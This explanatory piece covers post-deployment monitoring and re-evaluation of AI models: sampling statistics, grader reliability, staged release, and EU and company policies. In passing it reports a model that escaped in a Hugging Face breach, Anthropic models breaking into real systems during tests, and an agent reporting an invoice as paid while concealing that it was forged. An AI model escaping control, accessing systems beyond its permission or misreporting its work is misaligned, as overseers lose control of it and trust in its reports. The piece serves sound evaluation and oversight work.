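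A word count would not have detected "Android" becoming an insult, because the word was old. It would also miss a change like the EU's new limit for lead in workers' blood, which changed only the right answer. To catch that kind of change, somebody has to keep a list of answers that may go out of date and check them regularly.

People outside the company can help monitor a model after release. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists methods that include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and watching public forums. These work best for failures that users recognise. A voter who gets the wrong polling date from a model, for example, has no reason to complain until it is too late to vote.

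A company also can't monitor conversations when people download a model's weights and run them on their own computers. Sometimes a company could have monitored a model but didn't. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped in that incident. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs.

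An incident at one company can help another decide what to check in its own models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

### Collecting the conversations

A company that searches its traffic for the word "election" will miss the parent who asks whether a son who turns 18 on Sunday can vote that day. If the model fails mainly on questions like that one, the sample will make it look safer than it is. A sample of complaints will make the model look less safe than it is.

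The company can check its search by reading some of the conversations it left out. If the search picks out 1.5% of all traffic, all of it about the election, and 5 in every 1,000 of the remaining conversations are about the election too, then the true share is about 2% and the search is missing about a quarter of the relevant conversations.

The questions will also change as the election approaches. In the first week, people may ask whether the vote will really happen. In the last week, they will ask where their polling station is and what to do about a lost identity card. Finding no errors in a sample of answers from the first week is therefore only weak evidence that the model will answer well in the last week.

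Now that there is an election to ask about, the company can run its own tests instead of waiting for users. Testers can write questions themselves, or take 500 real ones and have a separate copy of the model answer each one 17 times. This is fast, and nobody relies on the answers. But the 8,500 replies from the second test cover only 500 questions, so it can easily miss a kind of question that makes the model fail.

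### Grading the replies

A grader has to be able to recognise the failure. Many companies use a language model as the grader, and if its training data also end before the election, it won't have the polling date either, so it may pass a confident, well-written reply that gives the wrong date. The company can give the grader the official date and the voting rules, but will have to update them if, say, a court postpones the vote.

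Some failures aren't visible in the reply. An agent may report that it has paid an invoice without mentioning that the invoice was forged. To catch this, the grader needs the record of tool calls and some way to tell which invoices were genuine.

If the grader catches only a share *c* of the failures, *n* conversations with no detected failure put the 95% limit on *r*₁ at about 3/(*cn*) instead of 3/*n*. With a grader that detects bad replies as well as GPT-4o detected toxic Chinese slang (55.8%), the company would need about 1.8 times as many conversations as with a perfect grader. At the Perspective API's 5.9%, it would need 17 times as many, and if the grader never detected the failure, no number of conversations would be enough.

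A company can estimate *c* by slipping replies with known mistakes into the sample and counting how many the grader catches. But planted mistakes may be more obvious than the model's own, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

False alarms are less of a problem here. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of 8,500 good replies, people have 85 false alarms to check. They should also read some of the replies it passed, since otherwise they won't find the failures it misses.

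### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all February's conversations contain false voting instructions. As before, 2% of conversations concern the new election, and *r*₀, the failure rate on everything else, is at most 3 in a million. For the weighted average of the two rates to stay below the target, the company needs

0.98 × 0.000003 + 0.02 × *r*₁ < 0.00001

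This gives *r*₁ < 0.00035, or about 3.5 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs about 8,500 election conversations without a failure. If it can't search for them and has to draw from all traffic at random, it needs about 425,000 conversations to get that many.

A company that cared only about the overall rate could use a simpler method. If it graded 300,000 random conversations from February and found no failures, it could put the overall rate below 1 in 100,000. The first method needs more random draws because it assumes that *r*₀ and *r*₁ are both at their upper limits. The simpler method also doesn't depend on the June result still holding for old kinds of conversation. But only about 6,000 of the 300,000 conversations would be about the election, so they would show only that *r*₁ is below 1 in 2,000.

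The first method also gives less than 95% confidence in its conclusion. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both are right could be as low as 90%. To be 95% sure of both, the company can use a 97.5% limit for each, which replaces the 3 in the 3/*n* rule with about 3.7. It then needs about 11,600 election conversations, or 580,000 random ones.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model whose true failure rate on election questions is 1 in 10,000, well within the target, still has a 57% chance of failing at least once in 8,500 conversations. The company could allow for one failure by planning a sample of about 13,400 conversations from the start. It shouldn't begin with 8,500 and add more only after seeing a failure, because that gives a bad model a second chance to pass.

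The next table shows how the numbers change for rarer features, with perfect grading and the original 95% limits.

| Share of conversations with the feature | Limit on *r*₁ needed to keep the overall rate under 1 in 100,000 | Clean conversations with the feature | Random draws to find them | Random draws to show that *r*₁ is under 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.035% | 8,500 | 425,000 | 150,000 |
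| 0.1% | 0.7% | 430 | 430,000 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 7% | 42 | 420,000 | 30 million |

The overall target gets very lenient as the feature gets rarer. In the last row, the company could meet the target while misleading 7% of the people who asked about the election. A target for *r*₁ itself, such as the 1 in 1,000 in the last column, would serve those people better, but checking it by random sampling would take 30 million conversations.

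How long this takes depends on the size of the service. A company with a million conversations a day, 20,000 of them about the election, could collect 8,500 in about ten hours. A firm with 1,000 conversations a day, 20 of them about the election, would need 425 days and finish long after the election. It could use the larger company's results for the same model, but it would have to assume that its own system prompt and users make no important difference.

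### Which failures a sample can catch in time

Testing after release works well for common features with failures that are easy to see and easy to undo. If the model gives the wrong polling date in 10% of election conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the first 30 is 96%. The company can then put the right date in the system prompt and write to the people the model misled. Those people will have lost very little if the vote is still a month away, but on polling day the same correction may be useless.

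Measuring behaviour after release works badly when the damage shows up late. Code with a security hole may run without trouble for months before an attacker finds it, and a company that counts complaints in the meantime will record none. Measurement is also little use when even one failure is too many. A sample of 8,500 conversations with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of 3.5 in 10,000, which is about seven failures a day on a service with 20,000 conversations daily. That might be tolerable if each failure were a badly worded answer, but not if each one emptied somebody's savings account. For actions like that, the company needs protection that doesn't depend on the model behaving well, such as a person approving every payment.

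When a company fixes a failure, its earlier clean results become weaker evidence of how the system will behave. Adding the polling date to the system prompt changes the input for every user, so the company has to test the new version again. If it retrains the model instead, even the million June conversations show only how the model behaved with its old weights.

Sometimes the only adequate response is to stop work. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, and that many research workloads involving its Astra model or cybersecurity remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

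### Releasing new tools in stages

A company can release a new tool to 1% of its users first, or withhold it until testers have tried it. It can't control when users encounter an event such as an election, so the nearest equivalent is to restrict what the model does, for example by having it send voters to the official election site until the company has checked the model's answers.

Suppose a new payment tool makes the model fail in 10% of conversations. If the company offers the tool to everyone and a million conversations take place before anyone notices, there will be about 100,000 failures. If the company allows only 100 conversations and grades them all before offering the tool more widely, there will be about ten.

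How fast to expand depends on how many failures the company is prepared to risk. If *n* conversations pass without a failure and the next stage has *g* times as many, the company can expect at most about 3*g* failures in that stage, by the 3/*n* rule. That is 3 failures if the next stage is the same size and 30 if it is ten times as large, whatever *n* is. This works only if graders finish checking one stage before the next begins, so if harm takes a month to show, each stage has to last at least a month.

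The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring" as an example of a safety measure. Companies don't always say what would make them stop expanding access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to select customers on 5 November 2026. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. CNA mentions no test result that the expansion depends on. A fixed timetable still limits early exposure, but it protects later users only if somebody can stop the expansion.

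The first users may also be unusual. Security professionals will notice faults that most people would miss, but they won't ask the same things as the general public, so finding no faults in the first stage is weaker evidence about the second than the formula suggests. Staged release also doesn't cover features added once everyone has access, unless the company stages the release of each new tool as well. For tools that other people run, the company would have to block any change to a tool's description until someone has tested it.

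### Wording a claim so that it can expire

In July, the company might publish this sentence:

> Our model gives false voting instructions in fewer than 3 in a million conversations.

Readers will take it as a promise about their own conversations, whenever they have them. A better version would be:

> We ran the model on a million conversations that we drew at random from our chat service between 1 and 14 June. Graders found no false voting instructions, so the rate for such conversations is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The sample did not cover elections called or tools added after 14 June. We will test again when either appears, and by 14 December in any case.

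This is much longer, but each part is useful. A business customer can see that the sample came from the chat service and not from its own product. Someone reading it in February can see that it doesn't cover the new election. The company can't list every missing feature, because it doesn't know what they will be, but readers can tell from the sampling dates that anything newer is missing.

Some people would see no need for the final deadline while the weights stay the same. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) says that a test of today's fixed models remains valid until the developer's next update. Future models might keep learning from their users, and it says tests of those models would gradually go out of date. It recommends that regulators ask how long a result will stay valid and what should trigger a new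 test.

Those recommendations make sense for fixed models too. The June result remains a correct record of how those weights handled June's conversations, but people use it to predict the model's behaviour in later conversations, and those predictions get less reliable as new events and tools arrive. A learning model's weights would change as well as its inputs, so even the 8,500 February conversations might come from many slightly different models.

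The six-month deadline is there for changes that nobody notices. Its length is a judgement, and back-tests on older models could improve it. For example, if those models' failure rates had often shifted within three months of release, six months would be too long.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of very large-scale harm. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

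Before release, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold, and any assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. This is close to the wording recommended above, but the signatory only has to publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

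After release, the company must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have "materially undermined" its explanation. Measure 7.6 gives examples:

- The model gets access to additional tools, or its capabilities or tendencies change materially in some other way.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
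- A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- Something happens that makes the earlier tests a poor guide to behaviour outside the test.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to users. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the process applies to major decisions such as a release or a significant update, and considers it far more demanding than current industry practice.

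New tools and integrations can require a new assessment, but only if they materially change systemic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether they do. Adding another calendar tool probably won't require one. The company may also never hear about an integration that a customer has built.

A company must also give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report. A company could argue that this covers a model with fixed weights and the same tools, even if the news it reads is completely different. The company would still have to update the report if it realised that recent events had undermined its tests. But the exception could remove the regular deadline when it is most useful, which is when nobody has noticed that problem.

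The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. A company can define these by time, user access or what the model can do, but it has to justify its choice. For example, it could run a set of tests every month or whenever it adds a tool.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The commitments on timing don't mention new tools or integrations. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to rerun the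 tests, so a new report could rely partly on old results.

Testing more often can lower the quality of the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished the previous round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU code, states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. This permits new tests after release but does not require them. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk may no longer hold. It also treats a single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. For some risks, such as influence operations, it thinks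 monitoring after release is better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI has a second set of rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. The company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting them, The Next Web reported, so customers who rely on a particular commitment should check that it is still in force.

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A model that mistakenly gives some voters the wrong polling date would probably fall outside both, and it may well not count as a systemic risk under the EU code either. The company that offers the model then largely decides whether anyone tests it on the February election.
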